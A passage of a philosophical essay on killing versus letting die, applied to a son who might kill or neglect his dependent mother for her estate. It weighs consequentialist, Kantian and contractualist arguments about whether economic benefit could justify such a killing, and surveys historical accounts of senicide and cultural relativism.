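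That preference is easy to explain without supposing that poisoning Ruth is a worse act than watching her die. She is in danger from the first Daniel every time he makes the tea, but from the second only if she has an accident. Philosophers who side with Rachels, including Helga Kuhse and Roy Perrett, similarly reply that people who see a difference between such cases are confusing the act with the agent's character. Perrett's *Killing, letting die and the bare difference argument* (1996) also defends the inference itself, in a form that requires only one pair of cases in which the bare difference between killing and letting die makes no moral difference.

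### Is the comparison fair?

Scott Hill disputes step 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he argues that Jones can either kill his cousin or let him die, while Smith can't merely let his cousin die, because the boy is in no danger until Smith arrives. Hill therefore adds a third man, who finds his cousin face down in the water and insists on drowning him instead of letting him drown. This seems worse than what Smith or Jones did, and Hill thinks the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die.

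Some critics suspect that the violence of the case misleads us, so Hill offers a gentler version in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*. Jones is about to gas his cousin painlessly when he notices that a leak from elsewhere will kill the cousin in the same way. In one case he leaves the leak alone, and in the other he repairs it and then releases his own gas. The second case is as if Daniel cleared Ruth's throat and then poisoned her tea.

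A son who did that would be alarming, but greed no longer explains what he does, because Ruth was about to die and he would have got the $300,000 anyway. Hill has considered a similar worry, that the killer merely wants more strongly to be the one who does it. He replies that this wish could make the act worse only if killing is worse than letting die, since nobody thinks worse of a murderer for insisting on wearing a green T-shirt. But a man who goes out of his way to kill his mother when he gains nothing by it seems to hate her or to enjoy having power over her, and we have seen that ill will makes people more blameworthy than greed does. Hill's extra case therefore changes the motive as well as the act.

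The philosopher Zak Kopeikin tried to keep the motives the same by using a coin. Two men each find a cousin drowning, and neither cares whether the boy dies by his hand. Each tosses a coin. The one who gets heads holds the boy under, and the one who gets tails watches. They seem equally bad. Hill answers that our judgement is unreliable when we notice how much depended on luck. If two drunk drivers hit the same kerb and one of them kills a family standing there, we judge him more harshly until somebody points out that only luck separated the two. Then they seem alike, although their acts had very different results. Hill may be right, but Jones, in Rachels's pair, also avoided killing by luck, since the boy happened to slip. Hill accepts that we should distrust our reaction to that pair for the same reason.

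Frances Kamm doubts step 3. She thinks we could permissibly kill Smith, but not Jones, if that were the only way to bring the child back to life. If so, we do see a difference between the two men, although it doesn't show when we only ask who is worse. Her theory suggests why. A person we let die loses only the life he would have had with our help, while a person we kill loses life he would have had without it. In Gain, Ruth would have had her five years without Daniel's help, but in Withheld Help, by the time he came into the kitchen, she needed his help to have them.

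The point about what each victim loses shows that two victims can lose the same number of years and still have different complaints. This doesn't depend on Kamm's reaction to killing Smith. Not everyone will share that reaction, and some who do may be thinking about punishment.

Shelly Kagan rejects step 2. Rachels assumes that if the difference between killing and letting die matters anywhere, it must matter in every pair of cases that are otherwise alike. Kagan traces this assumption to the idea that how bad an act is equals the sum of separate amounts for each of its features, and he asks why we should add these amounts rather than, say, multiply them. Somebody could also describe an equally well-matched pair in which the killing does seem far worse. If Rachels's inference were valid, the two pairs together would prove both that killing is worse than letting die and that it isn't.

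Judith Jarvis Thomson had made a similar point with a joke. In *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem*, she imagines one woman who kills a man by cutting off his head, and another who kills a man by punching him on the nose, knowing that his peculiar condition will make the punch fatal. The second woman behaves just as badly, but it doesn't follow that cutting off people's heads is in general no worse than punching them on the nose.

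Greed might hide a real moral difference between killing and letting die. Suppose an act is exactly as bad as its worst feature, and greed scores 10 for badness, killing 6, letting die 3 and pity 1. Smith and Jones then both score 10, but a doctor who acts from pity scores 6 if she kills and 3 if she lets the patient die. The difference affects how we judge the doctor, but we would never find it by comparing Smith with Jones. Rachels needs to rule out this possibility, although nobody has shown that morality works this way.

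### Quinn's separation of justification and blame

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defended the doctrine without claiming that Jones is any better than Smith. He thought that a person's right not to be harmed by us is much harder to override than her right to our help. This is a claim about what would justify an act, so it doesn't follow that an unjustified killing is worse than an unjustified letting die.

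Quinn illustrated this with break-ins. You have a right that neither the police nor your neighbours enter your home without your permission. The police need less reason than your neighbours do to override that right. Yet an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by a neighbour, and perhaps worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Quinn's explanation that blame depends "very much more on motive and expected harm" than on how easily the right can be overridden.

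Hill, Kamm and Kagan dispute whether Rachels's comparison is fair and what follows from it. Quinn explains that Smith and Jones are equally to blame because they are equally greedy and expect the same harm. How much it would take to justify what each of them did is a separate question, and the answer depends on the act. Greedy men are therefore a poor test of the doctrine, because all that either could offer as a justification is an inheritance, which comes nowhere near justifying a child's death, whether he causes it or allows it.

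To see the difference, we need a case where the agent has a weighty reason, such as this one from Fiona Woollard's *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*. You are driving two badly injured men to hospital when you notice a third man, Charlie, trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. If you stop to free him, the two men will die. Most people think you may drive on. Now suppose the boulder is blocking the road, and you can get through only by pushing it towards Charlie, which will kill him. Most people think you may not do that, though you have the same good motive and the outcome is the same. Similarly, Daniel might be justified in running past his choking mother to pull two children out of a burning house, but not in poisoning her to save them.

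So Quinn agrees with Rachels that Daniel is as much to blame in Withheld Help as in Gain, but denies that the two acts are equally wrong. On McMahan's measure, Gain is the more serious wrong because it would take more to justify. The reverse holds for Mercy and Gain, where it would apparently take the same to justify either killing, but Daniel is more to blame in Gain.

### The winter coat

Philippa Foot thought killing takes more to justify than letting die because our duties not to interfere with people are generally stronger than our duties to help them. Woollard reports her observation that we think it worse to murder someone for the price of a nice winter coat than to buy the coat with money we could have given to a famine charity. In both cases the person gets a coat and somebody dies. Foot also thought it nonsense to pretend that only the law distinguishes between letting people abroad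 starve and sending them poisoned food.

Rachels accepted this as a description of what people believe, but he thought the belief was false. In his 1979 reply, *Killing and Starving to Death*, he asks us to imagine someone who has a spare sandwich but carries on reading while a starving child is in the room. We would think that person a moral monster. Rachels then looked for a difference between this person and someone who gives nothing to famine relief. The starving are further away, but he didn't see how distance could matter. He thought that having too many people to save was no excuse for not saving one. Nor did he think it mattered that others could help, since if twenty people watch the child die, each of them is fully guilty. He concluded that we underestimate how bad it is to let people die, rather than overestimate how bad it is to kill them.

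He also argued directly that the two are equivalent. Killing is wrong mainly because the victim ends up dead and loses the good of her life, and letting somebody die when we could save her is wrong mainly for the same reason. If the reasons against both are the same, neither is worse. This argument has more force for anyone who thinks killing is wrong because the victim loses her future, since Ruth loses the same five years in Gain and in Withheld Help.

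One of Foot's allies, Richard Trammell, had offered a harder case. Suppose a thief will steal $1,000 from you unless you shoot a stranger. It would be very wrong to shoot. Now suppose somebody asks you for $1,000 to save a stranger who will die without it. You may have a duty to pay, but it seems weaker than the duty not to shoot. Rachels shared this reaction but distrusted it. Whether you shoot in the first case or refuse to pay in the second, you keep your $1,000 and a stranger dies. He suspected that we see a difference because it suits us, since comfortable people lose little under a strict rule against killing but would lose a great deal under an equally strict rule against letting people starve.

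Rachels is right that this belief is convenient, but Quinn had a reason for it that doesn't depend on convenience. He argued that if others could rightly kill a person whenever they had more to gain than he had to lose, he would have no real say over what happened to him, and his body would seem "to belong to the human community". A right against harm gives him that say, so it lapses if he wishes to be harmed, which is why consent can matter so much. On this account, nobody may kill the stranger to gain $1,000, though you at least have the right to refuse to give $1,000 to save him.

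Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this doesn't identify anything special about the right not to be harmed, because we could also give people a say by ranking rights over the upper half of the body above rights over the lower half. Woollard later filled this gap by arguing that for your body and belongings to be yours, you need protection from other people's intrusions, including demands that you put yourself at their service. So you need both a ban on others harming you and some freedom not to help them.

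This makes the doctrine more persuasive, but it also limits how far the doctrine can excuse Daniel. The freedom not to help protects people from having to hand over their lives and property to anyone who needs them, whereas clearing Ruth's throat or ringing for an ambulance would take Daniel a minute. Rachels noted that duties to help seem weak when we think of distant strangers and large sacrifices, but anyone standing beside the bath plainly has a strict duty to lift the child out, and Daniel is in the same position in Withheld Help.

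McMahan raises a different doubt. He considers a choice between killing one person and letting two die, and finds it hard to believe that how someone acts on one occasion could matter more than a whole human life. The doctrine does imply this, so its defenders have to say that the life we could save by killing doesn't give us a claim on the person we would have to kill.

### What the trolley shows

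Foot tested her view with a trolley driver who can either run over five people or steer onto another track and run over one. She thought he should steer towards the one, because he will kill somebody either way and it is better to kill fewer. She also considered a judge who can frame and execute an innocent man to stop a riot that will kill five innocent people. She thought the judge must not do it, because he would be killing one person to avoid letting five die.

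Thomson then replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch, who can either let five people die or turn the trolley and kill one. Turning it still seems permissible, which is a problem for anyone who thinks that killing is always harder to justify than letting die. Kamm responds by putting five people on each track. If killing were no harder to justify than letting die, the bystander could toss a coin, but everyone agrees that she must leave the trolley alone. So turning it towards one person is permissible despite the difference between killing and letting die. Thomson changed her mind in 2008, when she came to think that a bystander who wouldn't turn the trolley onto herself may not turn it onto a stranger. Whoever is right, the case doesn't help to justify a son who wants an inheritance, since he wouldn't be saving five other people.

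### Switching off, cutting off and taking away

Gain and Withheld Help are clear cases, but many real deaths of old people fall between them. Foot drew the line by the sequence of events that leads to the death. A person does harm if he starts the sequence or keeps it going when it would have stopped. He allows harm if he fails to stop it or removes something that was holding it back. Quinn asked instead whether a person's most direct contribution to the death is an action or an inaction. In his example, a man usually stokes his aged neighbour's furnace before it runs out of fuel. If he rushes off one day to save some friends and the neighbour dies of cold, he has let the neighbour die, not killed him.

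An agent can kill someone who would have died even if the agent had never existed. In the original cases, Ruth would have drunk harmless tea without Daniel, and she would have choked without him. But suppose an accomplice is waiting to poison her if Daniel loses his nerve. If Daniel gives her the dose, he has killed her, even though she would have died without him. Jonathan Bennett proposed a different test, on which someone does harm if most of the ways he could have behaved would have avoided it, and allows it if most of them wouldn't. This account makes the doctrine look hard to defend, because it is difficult to see why the number of alternatives should matter. Bennett thought we condemn killing more because it is usually easier to avoid, but Daniel would find it very easy both to refrain from poisoning his mother and to ring for help.

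Cases in which somebody takes help away are harder. In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, McMahan imagines a person jumping from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has placed below. If the person's enemy snatches the net away, he kills the jumper, but if the firefighter moves it to catch two other people, he lets the jumper die. Similarly, an enemy who sneaks into a hospital and switches off a patient's life-support machine kills the patient, while a doctor who switches it off with proper authority lets the patient die.

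Samuel Rickless suspects that motive is distorting these judgements and that we call the enemy a killer because of his malice. Woollard therefore compares two cases in which the agent has the same good motive, taking the net to save his wife, Violet, who is trapped in another building. She thinks he merely lets the jumper die, and acts permissibly, if the net is his own, but kills the jumper, and acts wrongly, if the net is the jumper's. This is valuable evidence for an act-based view, because ownership changes the verdict while the motive stays the same. In her other variation, the agent removes his own net to save money, because the heat will damage its expensive frame. Many people would call this murder, although they wouldn't say the same if he had refused to put the net there in the first place.

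According to McMahan, someone who removes a barrier merely allows the harm only if he provided the barrier himself and it either still needs his contribution or hasn't yet begun to work. Persson and Savulescu (2005), in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, object that this makes the line depend on whose resources they rightfully are, so that we call a death "letting die" because we already think the conduct permissible. On their own account, you let something happen if it would also have happened had you made no decision at all. Suppose that Ruth needs a breathing machine at home and Daniel wants her dead for the money. The two accounts give these results:

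| What Daniel does | McMahan | Persson and Savulescu |
|---|---|---|
| Switches off a machine that the hospital has lent her | Kills | Kills |
| Cancels the standing order from his own account that pays for the machine | Lets die | Kills |
| Pays for the machine by hand each month, and stops | Lets die | Lets die |
| Dismisses the nurses whom Ruth pays to run it | Kills | Kills |

The second and third rows differ only in how Daniel pays his bills. If killing is much harder to justify than letting die, Persson and Savulescu's account implies that a standing order makes a large moral difference. This doesn't trouble them, because they think the distinction has no moral importance. McMahan avoids this oddity by classifying cases according to who provides the help. Defenders of the doctrine who base it on rights, as Quinn and Woollard do, can accept that ownership helps to distinguish killing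 from letting die, but they can't then use that distinction as independent proof of what people are entitled to do.

The last row matters most for families. The $300,000 belongs to Ruth and pays for her care. A son who manages the account and quietly stops the nurses is taking away a protection that belongs to his mother, whereas Foot's coat-buyer withholds his own money from a good cause.

On the standard view, as Bronner (2018) describes it in *Two Ways to Kill a Patient*, a doctor who withdraws life-sustaining treatment lets the patient die and doesn't kill him. The British Law Lords took this view in 1993, when they authorised doctors to remove the feeding tube of Tony Bland, who was in a persistent vegetative state. Persson and Savulescu think the doctors caused his death, though they don't think this made removing the tube wrong. On their account, the doctors would have let him die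 only if they had waited for a bag of food to run out and not hung another. Experiments reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggest that many people's moral opinion of a case also affects whether they call it killing or letting die.

### The carer

So far it has not mattered that Ruth is a relative, but a family carer has usually taken on a duty to help. Rachels made this point about doctors, who are supposed to help their patients even if duties to help are generally weaker than duties not to harm. McLachlan, who defends a moral difference between killing and letting die, likewise holds that people involved in the same death may have different duties.

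The clearest parallel is a mother who doesn't feed her baby. Many people say that she kills it. McMahan, Persson and Savulescu all think that, strictly speaking, she lets it die, since it would also have starved if she had been unconscious. They think people say "kills" because her conduct is as wrong as a killing. Thomson holds that she doesn't let the baby die, because a person can let someone die only by conduct that he is at liberty to engage in. They all agree that the mother acts wrongly, and disagree only about whether she "lets the baby die". If Daniel has moved in with Ruth and agreed to cook for her, and then stops bringing her food, he is in the same position as the mother.

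His agreement binds him and also changes what other people do. Neighbours stop bringing soup, the nurses cancel their visits, and the doctor assumes that somebody is watching. If he then lets his mother starve, he has also, by taking the job, kept away the people who would have fed her, whereas a passer-by who ignores a woman in trouble leaves others free to help.

Some carers keep other helpers away on purpose. NZ Herald reported that a court in Napier, New Zealand, had found a woman guilty of failing to provide the necessaries of life to her 82-year-old mother. The woman's niece told Hawke's Bay Today that her aunt refused to let her speak to her grandmother, threatened visitors with the police and had nailed the windows shut. In *The Queen v Cindy Taylor Luana Taylor Brian Taylor*, another New Zealand case, the judge described a mother who had moved in with a couple. Her daughter had agreed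 to look after her and later joined them, and the mother had no real contact with anybody but those three. A person who shuts out other helpers is very like the enemy who takes away the net, and we can hardly say that she merely fails to help.

Past conduct can also strengthen a duty to help, even without an agreement. In an example Jason Hanna discusses, someone poisons a teapot in the morning, and one person will drink from it in the afternoon. If the poisoner has to choose between warning the victim and saving five strangers from drowning, it seems that he must give the warning, although a bystander should save the five. But he may not run over an innocent person to deliver the warning in time, even if five people are about to drink. So his duty is stronger than an ordinary duty to rescue and weaker than the duty not to kill. A live-in carer's duty is probably somewhere in this range too.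 If Daniel has to leave Ruth without heating for a night to save several people's lives, he may be justified, as the man with the furnace may have been.

Withholding food to get the estate sooner has no such justification, and a carer's freedom not to help doesn't excuse it. Caring for a parent can take over a person's life, and nobody has to do it for ever, but a carer who wants to stop must make sure somebody else takes over. Daniel may ring Ruth's doctor and say that he can't go on, but he may not simply stop bringing her meals.

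## Can economic need or benefit justify killing a dependent old person?

So far, we have considered the money as Daniel's motive. It could also be part of a justification, and whether a justification is sound doesn't depend on who offers it or what they feel. Someone with no stake in the estate might argue that Ruth's $300,000 could do so much good, or prevent so much hardship, that it would be right to kill her. To assess this argument, we can set aside Daniel's greed and ask what the money would achieve, and whether any benefit could be enough to justify killing her.

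### What $300,000 buys

Consequentialists judge the killing by its results, which are bad in Gain because Ruth loses five years and Daniel gets a boat. But suppose Daniel gives the whole estate to an effective charity. In *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, the American charity evaluator GiveWell lists four programmes that prevent malaria, supply vitamin A or encourage vaccination, and estimates that they save a life for between $3,500 and $5,500. Most of the people they save are small children, so it is cautious to assume that each gains fifty years.

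| | At $5,500 per life | At $3,500 per life |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved by Ruth's $300,000 | about 55 | about 86 |
| Years of life saved | about 2,700 | about 4,300 |
| Years of life Ruth loses | 5 | 5 |
| Lives saved by one year of her care bills ($60,000) | about 11 | about 17 |

On these figures, an act consequentialist, who judges each act by its own results, seems bound to say that Daniel should kill his mother.

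Ruth's age makes almost no difference to this calculation. If her neighbour Anna had the same savings and fifty years to live, killing her would take away 50 years of life and still save at least 2,700. People who argue that an old woman is expensive to keep therefore end up with an argument for killing anyone who has money. The calculation also applies to Daniel, because the $40,000 he spends on living each year would save about seven lives if he gave it away.

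In Fyodor Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment* (1866), a student makes a very similar argument. Raskolnikov, a poor young man, overhears him in a tavern telling an officer about Alyona Ivanovna, an old pawnbroker who has left her money to a monastery to pay for prayers. The student calls her useless, ailing and spiteful, and claims that her money could save dozens of families from ruin. In the translation on Project Gutenberg, he says, "One death, and a hundred lives in exchange—it's simple arithmetic!" When the officer asks whether he would kill her himself, the student says of course not, he was only arguing the justice of it. Raskolnikov is shaken because he has just begun to think the same thing.

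Raskolnikov kills the pawnbroker and then her half-sister Lizaveta, who comes home unexpectedly. The student had given the old woman's cruelty to Lizaveta as one reason for wanting her dead. Raskolnikov hides the stolen goods under a stone and never helps anyone with them. When he confesses to his friend Sonia, he first explains that his mother was poor and he needed money for his studies. Then he takes this back and says he wanted to find out whether he dared to kill. A novel can't prove anything about real killers, but Dostoevsky shows convincingly how an intelligent man can calculate the benefits of a killing because he already wants to conclude that it is justified.

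### Fear, error and rules

Most consequentialists deny that their theory implies that Daniel should kill Ruth, because the calculation that favors killing her omits too many consequences. If old people learned that their children might kill them for a good cause, they would be afraid, hide their savings and refuse help from the relatives they most need.

The estimates could also be wrong. GiveWell (2017) calls its own figures "extremely rough" because they depend on limited data, guesses and value judgements. In 2011 it found that errors had put another organisation's published estimate out by a factor of about a hundred. But even with an error that large, which would make the true cost $550,000 per life, Ruth's estate would pay for a little over half a life. That is about 27 years, still more than the five she would lose.

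Discovery would make a bigger difference. The law in many places stops killers from inheriting from their victims, so if the police caught Daniel, Ruth would probably have died for nothing. The charity would also lose donations, and if 300 donors each withheld $1,000 because a murderer had named it as his reason, the whole benefit would be gone. These harms may well be large enough to make the killing wrong by consequentialist standards, but they depend on other people finding out. Sidgwick accepted that, for a utilitarian, it could be right to do something secretly that it would be wrong to recommend openly.

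The remaining consideration is bias. Daniel is tired and stands to inherit, so he has every reason to overestimate what the money will do and underestimate what his mother's life is worth to her. He may also change his mind about the charity once he has the money.

Some consequentialists conclude that people in his position shouldn't make such calculations at all. Rule consequentialists, such as Brad Hooker, hold that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results, and such rules would surely forbid sons to poison their mothers. R. M. Hare proposed two levels of moral thinking. A being with perfect knowledge and no bias could work out the best act each time, but human beings should mostly follow firm principles, which they choose by careful thought at calmer moments and don't reconsider when tempted. A son who had absorbed the right principles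 would never seriously consider killing Ruth.

These replies give the right verdict on Daniel, but they may not explain why the killing is wrong. Suppose he makes no mistakes, gives away every dollar, and nobody finds out. On Hare's view, he was still wrong to trust his own judgement, but his act may have been the best one available. The act utilitarian J. J. C. Smart accused rule utilitarians of "rule worship" for keeping a rule even when they knew that breaking it would do more good.

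Ruth's own complaint is also missing, because the fear and lost trust harm other old people, while she dies without suspecting anything. If the risk of error made the killing wrong, she would have no complaint when there was no error. Rule consequentialists come closer, because the rule exists partly to protect people like her, but it protects her only while it gives the best total outcome. Imagine a public rule under which the state kills 10,000 dependent old people and spends their estates, $3 billion in all, on malaria. If costs stayed the same, that would save more than half a million lives, and it isn't obvious that old people's terror would outweigh them. The rule consequentialist can answer that taxes would be a better rule, since they would raise the money without killing anybody. That is true, but Ruth's right not to be killed shouldn't depend on how well the government collects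 taxes.

A consequentialist could reply that we are convinced Ruth has a special complaint because of useful moral training, so this conviction is no evidence against the theory. This reply is consistent, but anyone who accepts it must believe that Daniel did what was best in the perfectly secret, perfectly calculated case, and that their horror at it is a good habit that misleads them here.

### Price and dignity

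Kant would have thought it a mistake to put Ruth into the sum at all. In the *Groundwork*, he wrote that everything has either a price or a dignity. A thing with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, but whatever has dignity has no equivalent, so nothing can make up for its loss. Kant thought people have dignity because they can govern themselves by moral law, and he concluded that we must never treat anyone merely as a means. Daniel does this when he kills his mother for $300,000, whatever he buys with it.

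The obvious objection is that the 55 children have dignity too. Each is as irreplaceable as Ruth, and Daniel could prevent 55 such losses by causing one. A Kantian will answer that dignity limits what we may do to each person and isn't a quantity to maximize. Daniel doesn't use the children for anything when he fails to help them. He does have a duty to help people in need, but Kant left people some freedom over how and when to fulfil it, and the duty doesn't permit him to take Ruth's life to do so.

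Unlike the consequentialist replies, this explains why Ruth in particular has a complaint. It is only as strong as the case for a moral difference between using a person and failing to help one. Kant also ascribes dignity to people because they can govern themselves, so his argument has trouble with an old person who no longer can at all, as in severe dementia. McMahan's account of respect had the same gap.

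When health services refuse treatments that cost too much for the months they would add, they are dividing a shared budget among patients who all have a claim on it. This may seem to show that we routinely put prices on people, but it differs from Daniel's case because he has no claim on Ruth's money while she is alive.

### What could Ruth reasonably reject?

Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), offers another way to take Ruth's complaint seriously. On this theory, an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. We compare individuals' objections to living under different principles, and we do not add up many people's small objections to outweigh one person's large one.

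Ruth can plainly reject a principle that would let heirs kill dependent parents for money. Under it, she would lose her life, and long before that she would worry whenever she drank a cup of tea. If such killing is forbidden, Daniel can object only that he must wait for his inheritance.

Relief from a burden is a harder case, because a carer's objection to his situation can be serious. He may have lost his job, his savings and most of his friends. He can reasonably reject a system that leaves all the care to him. That gives him a complaint against his siblings or the state, which they could answer by sharing the work, but it doesn't give him a reason for killing Ruth that she would have to accept.

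The charity version is the most difficult. Contractualists don't add up the children's claims, but that alone doesn't protect Ruth. A single child can object to a principle that forbids the killing because she would lose fifty years, while Ruth would lose only five if killed. If only the years counted, the child's objection would be stronger. Contractualists therefore need Ruth's objection to include more than lost time. They can appeal, as Quinn did, to everyone's reason to want control over their own life and body. The child has a strong claim to help from people who can give it, but not a claim that somebody else should die to fund it.

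Critics of contractualism suspect that this argument is circular, and that we find it reasonable for Ruth to reject the principle because we already think it wrong to kill her. The suspicion isn't entirely fair, since we can understand her reason to want control over her life without first deciding what is wrong. But the argument depends mostly on that reason, and a philosopher who accepted it could condemn the killing without mentioning principles or rejection.

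### When the disaster is great enough

Few deontologists today think that a person's right not to be killed holds whatever the consequences. Many accept a threshold, meaning that killing an innocent person is wrong even if it would bring better results, unless the alternative is a sufficiently great disaster. The American philosopher Robert Nozick, a strong defender of rights, left open whether people may violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror".

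The threshold has to be higher than five lives, or the surgeon could take the healthy man's organs. Nobody has found a convincing way to set it. If it is a thousand lives, killing one person to save 999 is a terrible wrong, but killing him to save 1,000 is permissible or even required. Defenders can reply that many moral boundaries, such as the boundary of adulthood, are vague and can still separate clear cases.

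Some threshold deontologists might be tempted to allow killing Ruth to save 55 or 86 lives if there were no other way to save them, but there are other ways. Malaria is a disaster that kills about 600,000 people each year, but Ruth's death isn't needed to prevent any of those deaths. Any large donor could give the same amount, and so could Daniel over a working life. Someone who kills an innocent person to avert a disaster has to show that killing was the only way to avert it. Needing money almost never shows this, because the money can so easily come from another source.

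Economic need fails to justify the killing for the same reason. Daniel has three years before the estate runs out to find work, sell the house, ask relatives for help or apply for public support. Where the state pays for basic care, destitution will be miserable, but neither of them will starve. Real cases of survival need are found only in places where nobody could send for food.

### Food for four

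Imagine a family of five crossing the ice with 100 daily rations, 25 days from the nearest hunting ground. If they share the food equally, it will run out after 20 days and they will all die. If they leave one person behind, the other four will have exactly enough. Suppose they leave the grandmother. She loses at most 20 days of life, because if she came she would die with the others.

This differs from the case of the drowning man who beats an innocent man off a plank, because that victim might have kept the plank and lived. The grandmother has a weaker complaint, because the others are taking from her only what she can't keep. Kant also discussed the plank, in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). He held that necessity could not make it right to push the other man off, but that no court could sensibly punish it, since the threat of execution later would not deter a man about to drown.

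Even so, leaving any of the five behind would save the other four, so the family needs a further reason to choose her. They might choose her because she has the least life left, which is the reason McMahan gave for diverting the train towards Old, or because she can't help to pull the sledge. They might instead draw lots, so that everyone has the same chance. Scarcity can justify leaving someone behind, but the family must also judge what would be a fair way to choose that person.

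The Danish-Inuit explorer Knud Rasmussen recorded in *Netsilik Eskimo* how one community talked about such a choice in the early 1920s. ("Eskimo" was then the usual word, and many Arctic peoples now reject it.) The Netsilik, who live in Arctic Canada, moved camp constantly in winters when hunting was bad, and the old often fell behind. An old woman called Kigtaq regularly spent the night out on the ice because she couldn't keep up with her daughter and her son-in-law, Arfeq. Rasmussen, who found no other case of heartlessness despite thorough enquiries, asked whether people thought this treatment wicked.

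A man named Samik told him that nobody wished harm to old people, since "we ourselves might be old some day". Samik said some people thought that Arfeq should give Kigtaq better clothes, let her ride on the sledge or go back for her. Others excused Arfeq because he had been so unlucky in hunting that he could barely clothe his wife and children, who were closer to him and had their lives before them. He had only two dogs, and if he didn't reach the seals' breathing holes in the morning, his family wouldn't eat. Samik described the choice as between helping someone who was dying anyway and letting a wife and children starve.

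Samik's answer includes almost every consideration the philosophers raise, including necessity, the years each person has left, special duties to close family, and the thought that anyone might end up in the old woman's place. Also, Arfeq only failed to fetch Kigtaq, which on most accounts is easier to justify than killing her.

### What the records show

Senicide is the killing or abandonment of old people as a custom. Güth, McMillan and Battegay (2025), in *Uncovering the “Hidden” Relationship Between Old Age Assisted Dying*, trace it to a judgement, by society or by old people themselves, that the old no longer contribute. Raimund Pousset, a German writer on the subject, counted 162 peoples in the older literature who had practised it. But that literature varies greatly in quality. Anja Schulte reviewed the sources on native North America in 2001 and found hearsay and uncredited copying,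 along with some sound evidence.

Evidence about the Arctic comes mostly from explorers and ethnographers. Ethics of Suicide's *Arctic Indigenous Cultures*, which introduces an archive of their accounts, warns that outsiders filtered what they heard through their own assumptions. Practices also varied. Kaj Birket-Smith, in *Caribou Eskimo*, wrote that dutiful children helped parents who wished to die, and that families sometimes left a sick person behind because they feared either that they couldn't survive the burden or that they would come into contact with death. Diamond Jenness, who lived among the Copper Inuit, thought suicide extremely rare there. The anthropologist Asen Balikci later argued that the suicides explorers reported among the Netsilik were largely a result of recent upheaval, including emigration and the arrival of guns, rather than an ancient custom. Abandonment seems to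 have been rare outside famines, and the last known Inuit case dates from 1939.

The Chukchi, reindeer herders and hunters of north-eastern Siberia, also killed old people, but at the old person's request. The Danish anthropologist Rane Willerslev treats this as a form of sacrifice in his project at the Aarhus Institute of Advanced Studies (AIAS, *Rane Willerslev*). *«Voluntary death» and «new life» in Amguem tundra (Chukotka)* (Davydova, 2015) examines a request made in 1951 by the master of a camp, with whose household the ethnographer V. G. Kuznetsova was living. Since he was in charge of the camp, he was not obviously an economic burden.

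The Aché, who foraged in the forests of Paraguay, sometimes killed elderly people, especially old women, when food was very scarce or the group had to keep moving. In southern Tamil Nadu, India, families still kill elderly relatives, perhaps dozens or hundreds of times a year. This is illegal, but neighbours often regard it as mercy and seldom tell the police. In 2010 an 80-year-old man escaped after hearing his family discuss how to divide his land.

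Other well-known customs are probably legends. In eastern Serbia, people supposedly killed parents who had become a burden, a practice called *lapot*. In 1999 Bojan Jovanović argued that earlier scholars had mistaken a folk tale for history. In the tale, a grandson hides his grandfather to save him, and after a bad harvest the old man's knowledge saves the village. The moral of the tale is that people should respect the old, so it is poor evidence that a society approved of killing them. Japanese stories also describe *ubasute*, in which a family leaves an old relative on a mountain, but there is no evidence that it was ever common.

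### Different circumstances or different values?

People often cite such customs as evidence that right and wrong depend on culture. Rachels first replied, in *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism*, a chapter of his textbook *The Elements of Moral Philosophy*, that this conclusion doesn't follow. Societies have disagreed about whether the earth is flat, but that doesn't mean the earth has no particular shape. Likewise, disagreement about infanticide doesn't show that there is no truth about it.

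He then argued that the disagreement is smaller than it looks. A society's customs depend on its factual beliefs and physical surroundings as well as its values. If people refuse to eat cows because they think a cow might be somebody's grandmother, they share our view that eating a grandmother is wrong and disagree with us only about whether a cow could be one.

Rachels applied this to Inuit infanticide. Mothers nursed each child for four years or more and could carry only one as they travelled, and they had no birth control. Parents killed girls more often because men hunted for food and many died doing it. Families first looked for someone to adopt the baby, and killed it only as a last resort. Rachels concluded that the Inuit valued children much as we do, but "life forced choices upon them that we do not have to make".

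Rachels mentioned in one sentence that families left feeble old people out in the snow, and he did not discuss these people again. He argued that every lasting society must care for its young, because otherwise it would die out, but this does not extend to the old, since a society that neglected them could last for ever. For them he has to rely on his claim that every society needs a rule against murder, because nobody would feel safe without one. This claim gives more support, because most people hope to grow old, as Samik remarked. But Rachels also allowed that cultures differ over which exceptions to the rule are legitimate, and senicide might be one of those exceptions.

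If Rachels is right about the old, we would expect people to abandon them mainly when food runs out, and to regret it. Some Arctic evidence fits this well. According to Cornelius Osgood's account in Ethics of Suicide's *Arctic Cultures*, the Ingalik of Alaska abandoned people when they were desperate and starving, but thought they had no choice then. A healthy family that moved to its summer camp and left helpless relatives behind got a very bad reputation. The Ingalik told Osgood that others would simply say the family had killed them, which is much like Rachels's view of letting people die.

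On St. Lawrence Island, off Alaska, a relative who helped someone die at that person's request had to spend twenty days shut in the house under strict taboos. Alexander Leighton and Charles Hughes, who studied the custom in 1940, interpreted this partly as symbolic punishment for breaking a deeply held value. The islanders evidently did not think a good reason made the killing harmless. When several relatives took part, none had to observe the full restrictions, as if sharing the deed removed the guilt.

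Other cases fit less well. The St. Lawrence islanders usually gave suffering from illness, not hunger, as the reason for such deaths. Some believed that a man could save his sick son by dying in his place, and many Inuit believed that people who died by violence went to a better afterlife. Rachels could treat these beliefs like the one about cows, as factual disagreements and not moral ones. But the more of a society's religion we count as factual belief, the easier it is to say that its values match ours, whatever it does.

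Tamil Nadu is the hardest case for him. Many families there are poor, and some may sincerely see the killing as mercy. But the relatives of the man who escaped in 2010 stood to gain, since they were dividing his land. Once a community stops questioning deaths that poverty seems to excuse, greedy heirs can use poverty as an excuse too.

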